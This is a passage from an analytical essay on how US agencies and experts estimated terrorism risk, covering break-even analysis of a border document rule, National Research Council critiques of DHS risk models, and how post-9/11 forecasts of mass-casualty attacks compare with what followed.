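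At $3 million a life, the deaths come to $1.35 billion. About 1,200 of the injuries are more than minor, and at $79,000 each they add $0.1 billion. With other losses included, the total is roughly $2.7 billion, so a rule that costs $360 million has to remove 13 percent of it to break even (the critical risk reduction). If a life is worth $6 million and lasting disabilities count for more, the loss rises to $5.2 billion and the critical risk reduction falls to 7 percent.

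LaTourrette and Willis also tried halving and doubling the risk of terrorism. The table gives the critical risk reduction in each case.

| How casualties are valued | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Double the standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost productivity only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| $3 million a life, flat sum per injury | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| $6 million a life, injuries valued by lost quality of life | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

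They regard the top row as a lower bound on the loss because it ignores pain and suffering. The uncertainty is probably wider than the range in the table, because they chose to halve and double the risk as a test and say the overall uncertainty is difficult to characterise.

The estimate of 450 deaths a year matters more than the value placed on each death. The Cato Institute counted an average of about 11 terrorism deaths a year from 2002 to 2017. The model's figure is about forty times higher, even though it includes only people at work, not shoppers, hotel guests or passers-by. It may be too high partly because LaTourrette and Willis assumed every attack would come on a weekday afternoon, when most buildings are fullest.

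Rare, very large attacks could also explain the gap. If the 450 deaths a year came entirely from attacks that kill 3,000 people, there would be one about every seven years, and the chance of 16 years without one would be about 9 percent. If they came from attacks that kill 30,000 people, there would be one about every 67 years, and 16 years without one would be likely. The record is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too high, but not proof.

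The case for the border rule depends on those rare attacks, which would be far larger than any the United States has suffered since 2001. Mueller and Stewart's figures for the Fort Hood and Boston attacks average about $50 million a year over twelve years. If that were the whole expected loss, the rule would cost seven times as much as all the terrorism in the country, and its cost would exceed its benefits even if it ended terrorism completely.

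A cut of 7 to 13 percent is also a large effect for a document check, because the percentage applies to all terrorism in the United States. The check can stop only people who would cross a land border and whom better documents would expose, so they would have to account for at least that share of the expected loss. LaTourrette and Willis don't assess whether they do. They write that break-even analysis shows only "what a regulation needs to achieve, not what it actually will achieve".

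Their expected loss also leaves out government buildings and staff, and all indirect damage to the economy. Their cost figure leaves out any trade lost with Canada and Mexico. They also didn't count any reduction in smuggling, which would be a further benefit.

### What "one attack every hundred years" leaves out

An agency can instead pick one kind of attack and work out how many the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. LaTourrette and Willis do this for a nuclear bomb, using a slightly higher cost of $425 million a year for the rule. The insurance model contains 740 nuclear scenarios with an average loss of $42 billion, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents one detonation every hundred years. It would have to prevent one every 1,400 years if the loss were $625 billion, as in the worst scenario, or about one every five years if the loss were $2 billion, as in the mildest.

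Preventing one detonation a century is a harder test than it sounds. It requires that terrorists would otherwise set off at least one nuclear bomb a century in the United States, that they would bring it or themselves across a land border, that a passport check would stop them, and that they would not then find another way in. An official who sees only the break-even figure would not see these conditions, so Farrow and Shapiro's complaint about implicit assumptions is serious. LaTourrette and Willis think that single scenarios suit measures aimed at one weapon or one type of target. For a broad measure such as the border rule, they prefer to use the total risk, partly because a single scenario would count an attack as prevented even if the attacker had merely switched targets.

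### The 2010 review

Congress asked the National Research Council to assess how well DHS analysed risk. A committee examined six of the department's models and processes: its analysis of natural hazards, its work on protecting critical infrastructure, its formulas for allocating grants, a tool called TRAM that ranks the risks to an organisation's assets, its Biological Threat Risk Assessment, and a new framework for managing risk across the department.

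The committee considered the natural hazard models close to the state of the art. For floods, analysts have 50 to 100 years of river measurements and can extend them with traces of older floods in the landscape. They can also check a model's predictions against later floods. The results are still rough, but flood models stand out because their users know roughly how large the errors could be. The National Research Council says that uncertainty of a factor of three to ten, or even more, is not uncommon in mature risk assessments.

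The department's terrorism analysts rarely mentioned uncertainty to the committee, and nobody had properly tested most of their models. When the committee asked whether TRAM had been validated, the contractors replied that experts had not seen it produce counterintuitive results, or that the team had adjusted the model when they did. Such adjustments make a model's results match what the experts expect, whether or not the experts are right. The department's modellers also missed an opportunity for a real test. They projected the economic damage from Hurricane Ike in 2008 but did not compare the projection with what happened, on the grounds that the storm had taken a different track. The committee pointed out that they could have rerun the model with the actual track.

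Some of the numbers had no clear meaning. Experts gave a high metal fence with barbed wire a protection score of 71 and a six-foot wooden fence a score of 13, but no one at the department could say whether their ratio meant anything in terms of vulnerability. In a made-up example for downtown Chicago, security improvements raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78, which the department's analysts described as a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell whether this meant 31 percent fewer expected deaths, 31 percent less expected damage or something else. It also noted that if the scores were accurate only to within 20 percent, the true figures could be 63 before the improvements and 55 after them, which would mean security had got worse. Undefined measures are also a problem for AI companies, some of which have set capability thresholds (levels of AI ability that trigger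 stronger safeguards) without defining them exactly.

The committee did find uses for the models. At the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, a simulated bomb blast did more damage than engineers had expected, and managers then compared several combinations of reinforcement and guards before choosing one. The simulation helped because engineers understand explosions well, but nobody had comparable knowledge of how often someone would bring a bomb. The National Research Council advised having "only low confidence" in most of DHS's risk analyses until the department fixed the faults.

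### Adding scores and ranking risks

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, gave out more than $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008, over half of it through programmes that used some form of risk analysis. According to the National Research Council, FEMA usually based 20 percent of an area's risk score on threat and 80 percent on consequence. It treated every area as equally vulnerable because it lacked the staff and time to assess them all.

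Weights like these normally mean that an analyst adds the scores together, whereas expected loss requires multiplication. The difference can reverse the order of two risks. In this invented example, both scores are exactly proportional to the real quantities, so the scoring itself adds no error:

| | Yearly chance of attack | Loss | Expected loss a year | Threat score | Consequence score | Weighted sum |
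|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large port | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million | 0.1 | 10 | 8.02 |
| Small port | 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $20 million | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |

The large port gets more than twice the small port's score, even though the small port's expected loss is 20 times as large. The sum also understates improvements in security. If the government made an attack on the large port impossible, the expected loss there would fall to zero, but the score would fall only from 8.02 to 8.

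FEMA gave threat so little weight because it doubted that anyone could foresee new kinds of attack. It cut the weight to 10 percent in some programmes so that the results would depend less on guesses about terrorists. In practice the formula mostly tracked population, which is a defensible way to allocate money but doesn't require a terrorism risk score. The committee thought the grant programmes were reasonably run, given the political limits on them, and recommended that FEMA openly call population density the main criterion.

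Rankings discard even more information. Suppose three threats have expected losses of $100 million, $1 million and $0.9 million a year. A programme that halves the largest saves $50 million but leaves the ranking unchanged. A programme that cuts the middle one to $0.8 million saves only $200,000 but moves that threat from second place to third. TRAM's users compared security options by how they changed the rankings, and the committee warned that this could mislead them.

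The department's first bioterrorism assessment, from 2006, had a similar fault. A separate committee reviewed it in the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The National Academies, to which the Council belongs, explain that the department divided all its results by an unpublished constant so that the average risks of the biological agents added up to 1. A reader could learn that one agent was three times as risky as another, but not whether the two together would kill one person a year or a thousand. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly complained that the department's process did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other forms of terrorism or with natural disease. It also thought that the department emphasised disastrous scenarios and paid little attention to what is known about terrorists'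 intentions and abilities.

### Attackers who adapt

The 2008 committee objected mainly that the bioterrorism assessment treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. The department's contractors divided an attack into steps, including the attackers' choices, and experts put a probability on each choice. Engineers developed this technique for accidents in complex machinery, where it works well because strengthening a pipe does not make the valve beside it more likely to fail. Terrorists, however, respond to defences, and the National Academies cite 9/11 as a case in which they adapted their methods and picked targets they had a good chance of hitting. In the draft that DHS (2008) received before publication, the committee wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

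The error matters most when officials use the model to choose defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts expect a group to use agent A with 70 percent probability and agent B with 30 percent. An attack with A would do $10 billion of harm and an attack with B $8 billion, so the average attack does $9.4 billion. A new vaccine would cut the harm from A to $1 billion. If the probabilities stay fixed, the average falls to $3.1 billion and the vaccine saves $6.3 billion per attack. If the group hears about the vaccine and always uses B instead, an attack does $8 billion of harm and the vaccine saves only $1.4 billion. Assuming fixed probabilities therefore makes the vaccine look four and a half times as valuable as it is. If the group can make only A and gives up, the same assumption understates the vaccine's value.

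Lakdawalla observes in *Homeland Security Regulation* that guards, fences and metal detectors tend to send attackers elsewhere, while an evacuation plan for a skyscraper saves lives without necessarily doing so. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, concentrates on the burdens that defences impose on terrorists, but warns that groups adapt to regain the abilities they have lost.

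DHS rejected most of this criticism. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they make decisions, and that one committee member had accepted in a meeting that this was possible. It also objected to the committee's proposed alternatives, in which terrorists always choose the most harmful attack. DHS argued that a terrorist group was unlikely to know which early choices would be deadliest, since the US government itself, after a decade of sophisticated modeling, could not always predict the results of biological attacks. It said a realistic model would need to include what terrorists believe an attack would do, and it had no data on this.

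The department rightly objects to treating terrorists as perfect planners. Its argument for fixed probabilities works for estimating the risk at one moment, but not for comparing defences. Probabilities that account for how terrorists respond to today's security do not account for how they would respond to a vaccine that the government may buy next year, so the department would have to ask the experts again for every option.

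The two sides also disagreed about the arithmetic. The National Research Council reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. DHS admitted to one mistake, which it had since corrected, and said it had made no difference. It added that a simpler analysis run alongside the main one had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. That agreement is mildly reassuring about the order of the threats but isn't evidence about their size.

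### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Some specialists think that numerical risk assessment does more harm than good here. Brown and Cox, whose objections to break-even analysis Stewart and Mueller tried to answer, wrote a paper called *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in a 2009 report cited by the National Research Council that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have never occurred. Adding detail doesn't help; the bioterrorism model needed many more expert judgments than the few people who knew the subject could support.

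Other specialists disagreed. DHS published a letter from the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled leading researchers about the 2008 review. According to DHS, the poll and the academic literature showed that asking experts for the probabilities of terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst open to scientific debate. Some of the researchers thought an analysis without such probabilities would have serious shortcomings. DHS had commissioned the poll to defend its own work, but the committee's position also had a weakness, because its chair had developed one of the replacement models it proposed.

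The 2010 committee recommended models in which attackers and defenders respond to each other, along with written scenarios and descriptions of harms that are hard to measure. It also advised the department not to combine terrorism and natural disasters in one measure of risk. That would avoid much false precision, but Congress still has to divide money between flood defences and bomb detectors, and any division implies a view about which danger is greater. As a partial solution, the committee suggested looking for spending that helps against several dangers at once. Between 2001 and 2006, for example, preparedness grants helped to double the number of epidemiologists and other public health staff hired for emergencies, who are useful in a flu epidemic as well as a biological attack.

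Models of how attackers respond still require judgment, because data about terrorists' aims and beliefs are as scarce as data about attack rates. The RAND border study is a better guide to using weak data than the bioterrorism assessment, because its readers can replace any input they doubt and see how the answer changes. The Department of Health and Human Services, which buys vaccines and drugs against biological attacks, could not do this with the bioterrorism results because it received a document without the software or the main data. It declined to rely on either the 2006 or the 2008 edition. Its staff told the 2010 committee that they could make "much better decisions" with the database and the intermediate results.

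### What the department changed

After the 2008 review, DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable". It had already made several changes in the 2008 edition of the bioterrorism assessment, and it budgeted for work on models of terrorists' decisions starting in fiscal 2009. Two years after the review, the National Research Council called the response incremental. DHS still planned to use estimated probabilities for intelligent attackers, and the model was still so complex that only the contractor that built it could run it. A DHS official told the committee that other users, including the Department of Defense and the White House, were satisfied with the model.

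Border regulators kept break-even analysis and tried to improve it. In November 2011 they sponsored a workshop where, according to RAND, specialists concluded that a full benefit-cost analysis of security rules was probably neither attainable nor desirable. The proceedings recommend break-even studies that describe more fully the conditions under which a rule's benefits would cover its costs, and that explain explicitly how the rule is supposed to prevent harm. They also recommend common standards across the department for collecting expert judgments, and introducing rules in stages or through pilot schemes so that officials can compare places with and without them. A pilot scheme can show whether a document check catches more false papers, but attacks are too rare for it to show how many the check prevents. Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020), in *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing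 and Cost-Saving Technologies*, found that the costs of homeland security research projects were often readily available but the security benefits were still highly uncertain.

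## How did forecasts of mass-casualty terrorism turn out?

The highest forecasts were wrong. In the years after 9/11, officials and experts often put the chance of a major attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at 20 to 60 percent within a decade, and sometimes much higher. No attack of the kind they feared followed. Twenty years without one is strong evidence against a forecast of 20 percent a year, but hardly any evidence against a forecast of 1 percent a year. Even a 1 percent annual chance would be a serious danger if the attack could kill many thousands of people.

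### The Lugar survey

Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, ran the best documented of these exercises. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. He left out serving members of the administration. Eighty-five people replied, including former defence secretaries and a former director of the CIA. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, gives their estimates of the chance of each kind of attack:

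| Attack | Five years, median | Five years, average | Ten years, median | Ten years, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

The nuclear question was about an explosion in an attack anywhere in the world, by either a government or terrorists, and 79 percent of respondents thought terrorists were more likely to be responsible. The biological and chemical questions were about a "major" terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities". The radiological question was about an attack that affected a major portion of a city with a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

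The averages don't show how widely the experts disagreed. One expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at zero, and four put it at 100 percent. Of the 80 who estimated the chance of a chemical attack over the same period, 14 said 5 percent or less and another 14 said 60 percent or more. A minority of very high answers pulls most of the averages well above the medians.

Nearly twenty years later, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-analysed the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. None of the attacks had occurred. For each question, at most 5 percent of the experts had put the chance at zero.

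The experts also overestimated how many new countries would acquire nuclear weapons, a forecast that is easier to check. On average they expected 1.8 new nuclear states within five years and four within ten. Only North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, became a nuclear state in that time.

Lugar added that the combined risk of some kind of attack was as high as 50 percent over five years and 70 percent over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. Lugar warned against compounding the four risks, because they are not independent. But compounding the medians as if the risks were independent gives 48 percent and 67 percent, so his figures may be these results rounded up.

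Lugar wrote that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but many people who cited it ignored this. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite the survey and classed 105 as uncritical. Fifteen of those raised doubts but used the numbers anyway, and the other 90 raised none. In the study's appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) reproduce some plain misreadings. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, ran a headline that gave the 70 percent estimate for all four kinds of attack combined as the chance of nuclear terrorism. A paper on terror warnings reported the 29.2 percent chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world as the chance of one on the United States. Still, the survey seems to have had little effect on policy. Booker and colleagues found only three federal documents that mention it, so it is better evidence of what experts believed than of why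 the government spent what it did.

### Other forecasts from 2002 to 2015

Some officials were much more certain than Lugar's experts. In a 2024 article on the Cato Institute website, John Mueller recalls that intelligence officials told reporters in 2002 that there might be up to 5,000 al-Qaeda-trained operatives in the United States. After several years of searching, the FBI had found no al-Qaeda cells in the country. Its director, Robert Mueller, then told a Senate committee that he was "very concerned" about threats the bureau might be missing. In 2003, John Negroponte, the American ambassador to the United Nations, saw a high probability that al-Qaeda would attempt an attack with an unconventional weapon within two years. In May 2004, the attorney general, John Ashcroft, warned of a major attack within a few months and said preparations for it might be 90 percent complete.

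The estimate of 5,000 is the easiest of these claims to judge because it was about people who were supposedly already there. Some might have left or hidden well, but thousands is hard to reconcile with a long search that found no cells.

In 2007, Richard Garwin, a physicist who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, gave Congress the highest numerical estimate. He put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city at "maybe 20 percent per year", though he said it could be 10 percent. In Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis replied that 20 percent a year compounds to nearly 90 percent over ten years and 99 percent over twenty. He thought the true chance was about a tenth of Garwin's figure because the material for a bomb is so hard to get.

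Lewis preferred a model by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, that breaks the probability into steps. In Bunn's worked example there are two groups capable of nuclear terrorism, and each has a 30 percent chance a year of trying to obtain a bomb or the material for one. They might steal it, buy it on the black market or persuade a government to hand it over, and on average one try in five succeeds. A group that succeeds has a 40 percent chance of ending up with a working bomb and then a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it:

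0.6 attempts a year × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 3.4 percent a year

That comes to just under 30 percent over ten years, almost the same as the average in Lugar's survey.

In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commission thought it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency" (The Washington Times, 2008). It considered a biological attack the biggest threat, though it accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological abilities were still rudimentary.

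A Cato Institute commentary complained that in more than 100 pages the commission never explained how it reached this forecast, except to say that it had talked to many experts. A 2009 public health paper, *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, makes the same criticism more mildly, although it takes the danger seriously and proposes ways to reduce it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* objects that policymakers treated bioterrorism as imminent with little analysis of who the attackers might be.

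Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and one of the commissioners, had been making such forecasts for years. In 1995 he saw "every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade unless governments took determined action. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* he wrote that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America was more likely than not in the coming decade. In 2006 he made the same forecast for the next ten years.

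The last of these exercises, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015), surveyed 59 people with experience in biology, medicine, public health and national security. The participants answered anonymously, read one another's answers and could then change their own. On average, they put the chance of a biological attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years at 57.5 percent, according to an Ars Technica report reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Risk* (2015). Even after this exchange, individual answers ranged from 1 percent to 100 percent. The ten years ended in 2025 with no known attack of that size.

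### What can twenty quiet years show?

If an attack has the same chance p every year, and one year does not affect the next, then:

chance of no attack in n years = (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to several yearly chances, with the forecasts that roughly correspond to them.

| Yearly chance | No attack in 10 years | No attack in 20 years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% | Garwin |
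| 10% | 35% | 12% | Garwin's lower figure |
| 6.9% | 49% | 24% | Allison (51% in ten years) |
| 3.4% | 71% | 50% | Bunn; Lugar's nuclear average |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | |
| 0.15% | 99% | 97% | |

Suppose that in 2005 someone thought a 20 percent yearly chance of an attack and a 1 percent yearly chance were equally plausible. After twenty years without an attack, that person should favour the lower figure by about 70 to 1, because the quiet years were about 70 times as likely under it. Someone undecided between 1 percent and 0.15 percent would have learned almost nothing, since the same twenty years favour the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1. That person still wouldn't know whether an expensive defence is worth buying, because the expected loss at 1 percent is nearly seven times that at 0.15 percent.

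Twenty years without the forecast attack rule out a yearly chance above about 14 percent, by the usual statistical standard of rejecting a hypothesis that gives the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. This test rejects Garwin's main estimate but not his lower one. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 percent would take about 300 years without an attack.

The formula also assumes a steady risk. If most of the danger comes from the occasional capable group, the evidence against a high average rate is weaker.

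Booker and colleagues make a similar calculation but draw too strong a conclusion from it. They write that accurate forecasters would mostly have given answers of 10 percent or less for a five-year period. But by their own arithmetic, if the chance of an attack were 15 percent in every five-year period, twenty years would pass without one about half the time. Purely as an illustration, they also take the survey answers as the experts' collective starting view and update it for the years without an attack. This lowers the average chance of a nuclear attack in five years only from 16.4 to 12.8 percent.

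The survey's forecasts did worse as a set than any one of them did alone. If the four kinds of attack were independent, the ten-year averages would imply about a 20 percent chance that none of them would occur in ten years. Extending the five-year averages at the same rate to twenty years would give about a 2 percent chance of none. The experts didn't forecast that far ahead, and the four risks probably rise and fall together, which makes it more likely that none of the attacks would occur. Even so, the averages were very probably too high as a set, although nobody can say which of the four was furthest off.

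Allison has defended his forecast with the same arithmetic. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) says that he bet $51 against his colleagues' $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur by the end of 2014. He lost, but compares the forecast to a coin with a 51 percent chance of landing heads. One tail would be very weak evidence about the coin's odds, and two in a row would happen about one time in four. He then made a second forecast, again of 51 percent or higher, for the decade ending in 2024. That decade also passed without a nuclear attack.

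Allison is right that two misses do not refute a forecast of 51 percent, but they do favour lower forecasts. Someone who had said 5 percent for each decade gave the actual outcome a 90 percent chance, nearly four times as high as Allison did. He writes that it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" to prove him wrong. If so, the record can't do much to support him either, and the case for his figure has to rest on how he arrived at it. In 2018 he called the figure a judgment from his gut.

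Bunn's model is easier to test because it includes events that should happen more often than nuclear explosions. Under his example figures, there should have been about 12 serious attempts in twenty years to obtain a nuclear bomb or the material for one, and two or three should have succeeded. The chance that none would succeed was only about 8 percent. No terrorist group is known to have obtained a bomb or enough material to make one. A group might have bought material undetected, so this is weaker evidence than a full count would be. But it suggests that the example was too pessimistic about the early steps, which the absence of explosions alone could not show.

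### Did prevention make the forecasts wrong?

Allison's forecast assumed that the world stayed on "the current path", and the Graham-Talent commission's assumed that the world failed to act. If governments then acted, the absence of an attack does not necessarily mean the forecasts were wrong. Allison adds that a danger can be called both inevitable and preventable without contradiction. An attack with a 10 percent chance each year is almost certain to occur within fifty years, but if precautions cut the annual chance to 1 percent, there is a 60 percent chance that none will occur in that time.

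Governments acted to reduce the nuclear danger. By Allison's count, the number of countries with material that could fuel a bomb fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 by 2016. More than fifty civilian reactors shut down or switched to fuel that is useless for weapons. Ukraine gave up about 15 bombs' worth of material by 2012, two years before Russian forces seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings in the east. The United States and its allies also killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. These measures very probably reduced the risk, but they don't show how high it was to begin with.

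These measures don't explain why Allison's second forecast missed, however. By 2018 he had listed them all and weighed them against developments that raised the risk, such as North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of most nuclear security cooperation between Russia and the United States. He still put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 above one half. Unless prevention improved greatly after 2018, either he was unlucky or his estimate was too high.

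It is harder to judge whether the commission's condition was met, because nobody defined decisive action. In January 2010 the commission repeated its warning, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010), and called a bioterrorist attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies" highly likely within four years. It evidently did not believe that the world had acted as it asked. No such attack had occurred when the four years ended in early 2014, and governments would have had to make very rapid progress to prevent one that had been highly likely.

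A forecast that depends on policy should give the probability of an attack both if governments take particular steps and if they don't. A forecaster who gives only the second probability can claim to have been right if an attack happens and can credit the warning if none happens.

### What would have counted as an attack?

The commission's wording also leaves open what would have fulfilled the forecast. It set no minimum number of deaths, and US federal law defines a weapon of mass destruction broadly enough to include an ordinary bomb. In April 2013, eight months before the commission's deadline, prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using such a weapon. A reader who wanted to call the forecast a success could therefore cite that pressure-cooker bombing, which killed three people, although the commission's report is about nuclear and biological weapons and it did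 not mean attacks of this kind.

The other forecasts have similar gaps. Lugar did not say how many deaths were "numerous". Insurgents in Iraq set off several chlorine truck bombs in 2007, but most of the people they killed died from the blast, so it is debatable whether those attacks count as major chemical terrorism. Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, but that clearly doesn't count because Lugar asked about terrorists. In the Boddie survey, an attack only had to affect 100 people to count. A religious sect in Oregon made about 750 people ill in 1984 by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and a repeat would have met that standard without killing anyone.

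In his 2004 book, as both the 2008 commentary and John Mueller quote it, Allison expected a nuclear attack "on America". In 2018 he recalled predicting one "somewhere in the world", a broader forecast that was more likely to come true, but neither attack happened.

Vagueness can push estimates up as well as make them hard to check. An expert who pictures a small poisoning gives a high probability, which a reader who pictures a plague takes as the probability of a plague. Averaging 59 people's answers does not solve this, because each person may have a different event in mind. A probability for AI-enabled attacks has the same problem unless the forecast specifies a date, a minimum death toll and what the AI must have contributed.

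### The warning of June 2024

In June 2024 Allison and Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director, warned in *Foreign Affairs* of "a serious threat of a terrorist attack in the months ahead". They thought the warning signs were as strong as those before 9/11. They relied partly on Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, who had told Congress that Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel had raised the threat from foreign terrorists to a new level. They were especially worried that terrorists would cross the southern US border. Among other measures, they wanted the president to use emergency powers at the border and the intelligence agencies to expand covert action against jihadist groups abroad.

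Mueller replied that the country had heard such alarms many times. In the two decades after 9/11, about 125 Islamist plots against the United States had killed about 100 people, or five a year. He saw no clear sign that the danger had grown and thought the authorities were stopping plots with familiar methods. Even if attacks did increase, he expected the country to manage without extraordinary measures.

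Another Cato Institute reply accused Allison and Morell of ignoring the base rate. From 2002 to 2023, foreign-born terrorists killed an average of two people a year on American soil, which put a person's yearly chance of dying in such an attack at about one in 157 million. Nobody who had entered the country illegally had killed anyone in a terrorist attack there since 1975. Starting in 2002 leaves out 9/11, so the figure of one in 157 million is a poor answer to people warning of another such attack. Counting from 1975 includes 9/11 and raises the yearly chance to one in 4.5 million.

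On 1 January 2025, less than seven months after the warning, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The driver, a Texas-born US Army veteran, had declared his support for the Islamic State. It was the deadliest Islamist attack in the United States since 2016.

Taken literally, the warning came true. The attack also counts against Mueller's confidence that the authorities were keeping up with the plots. It killed nearly three times as many people in one morning as Islamist terrorists had killed in an average year. The base rate in the second reply would not have covered the attack, because it included only foreign-born attackers.

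The attack is much weaker evidence for Allison and Morell's claim that the danger had risen. If deadly Islamist attacks came at a steady rate of, say, one every two years, a warning issued on a random day would be followed by an attack within seven months about one time in four. The attack also doesn't support their main proposals. The attacker was born in Texas, so emergency powers at the border could not have kept him out, and he appears to have planned the attack alone. He killed less than 0.5% as many people as died on 9/11, to which they had compared the warning signs.

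Allison and Morell gave no probability or minimum size for an attack, so both sides could cite New Orleans as support. Mueller had never said attacks would stop, and the 14 deaths fit his view that terrorists keep trying but usually do limited damage. The attack is not evidence for or against the older forecasts of mass killing with unconventional weapons, because the driver used a rented truck.

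### Why were the estimates too high?

Advocacy is one likely reason. Lugar had co-written the 1991 law under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and he hoped the survey would win support for more work of that kind. His staff emphasised the percentages because they expected journalists to report them. None of the experts thought their country was spending too much on the problem, and 79 percent thought it was spending too little. People who sincerely believed the danger was great would give the same answers, so this doesn't show that anybody exaggerated on purpose. But the people who worry most about a threat are the most likely to make a career of studying it, as the philosopher Michael Huemer has pointed out. Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* added that experts gain prominence and funding when their subject seems more dangerous.

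The biologists in the Boddie survey gave lower estimates than the other participants. Perhaps they knew better how hard biological weapons are to make. They also had an interest in giving low estimates, since the government had recently stopped funding some influenza research over fears of misuse, and high estimates might have brought more restrictions.

Allison acknowledges that he "may have slipped from analysis to advocacy". He adds that it hardly matters whether the chance of a nuclear attack is 51 percent or 15 percent, because the harm would be enormous and the precautions are cheap. That is a good argument for removing uranium from a poorly guarded reactor, which is worth doing at either probability. But when a programme costs tens of billions of dollars a year, a threefold difference in probability can decide whether the money is well spent.

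Some of the experts may also have used 50 percent to mean that they had no idea. Booker and colleagues found that 12 percent of the answers to Lugar's eight questions about attacks fell between 50 and 59 percent, compared with only about 4 percent in each of the ranges just below and above. For an event as rare as a nuclear attack, answering 50 percent to mean "I don't know" raises the average. The effect was probably small. Of the 79 answers on a nuclear attack within ten years, 13 were between 50 and 59 percent. If all 13 were exactly 50 percent, dropping them would lower the average only from 29 to 25 percent. Dropping the four answers of 100 percent instead would have about the same effect.

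Many participants also answered questions outside their own field. Nearly all of them answered nearly every question, from the black market in uranium to germ weapons, although Lugar had told them they could leave questions blank. Booker and colleagues doubt that any of them was an expert in everything.

Officials' incentives may matter more than any of this. According to the second Cato Institute reply, Congress punishes analysts for attacks they fail to predict and forgets their predictions of attacks that never happen. The inquiries into the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons were an exception. If a missed attack is twenty times as bad for an official as a false alarm, it makes sense for the official to issue a warning whenever the chance of an attack is above about 5 percent. That may even be good for the public when the response takes little money or effort. But a well-informed official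 could then sincerely warn of an attack that has a 95 percent chance of not happening, so the warning does not show that an attack is "more likely than not".

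## When were threats underestimated, and how much do rare large attacks matter?

Governments have underestimated attackers as well as overestimated them. Before 9/11, and again before the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, officials had warnings but expected a smaller attack or one somewhere else. Attacks that large are rare, but one of them can do more harm than decades of ordinary terrorism. Allowing for them does not justify the $75 billion a year of new American security spending if the worst case is another 9/11, though it might if the worst case is a nuclear explosion in a city.

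### The warnings before 9/11

In the summer of 2001 the US government expected al-Qaeda to attack. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the president's daily intelligence brief carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September. In late June an advisory warned of a high probability of near-term "spectacular" attacks. American forces in six countries went to their highest level of alert, and the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain.

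Most officials assumed the attack would come abroad. On 2 July the FBI told federal agencies and local police that it had no information indicating a credible threat inside the United States, though it could not rule one out. Three days later the CIA warned the attorney general of an imminent attack, but discussed only threats overseas. On 6 August President Bush received an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year about bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about an attack at home. The National Security Council did not meet to discuss it.

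Officials had also considered suicide hijackings before 9/11. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) describes a 1999 paper by Federal Aviation Administration analysts that listed a suicide hijacking among the things bin Laden might try. The analysts judged it unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" over the release of prisoners. They were assuming that al-Qaeda wanted what earlier hijackers had wanted. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea.

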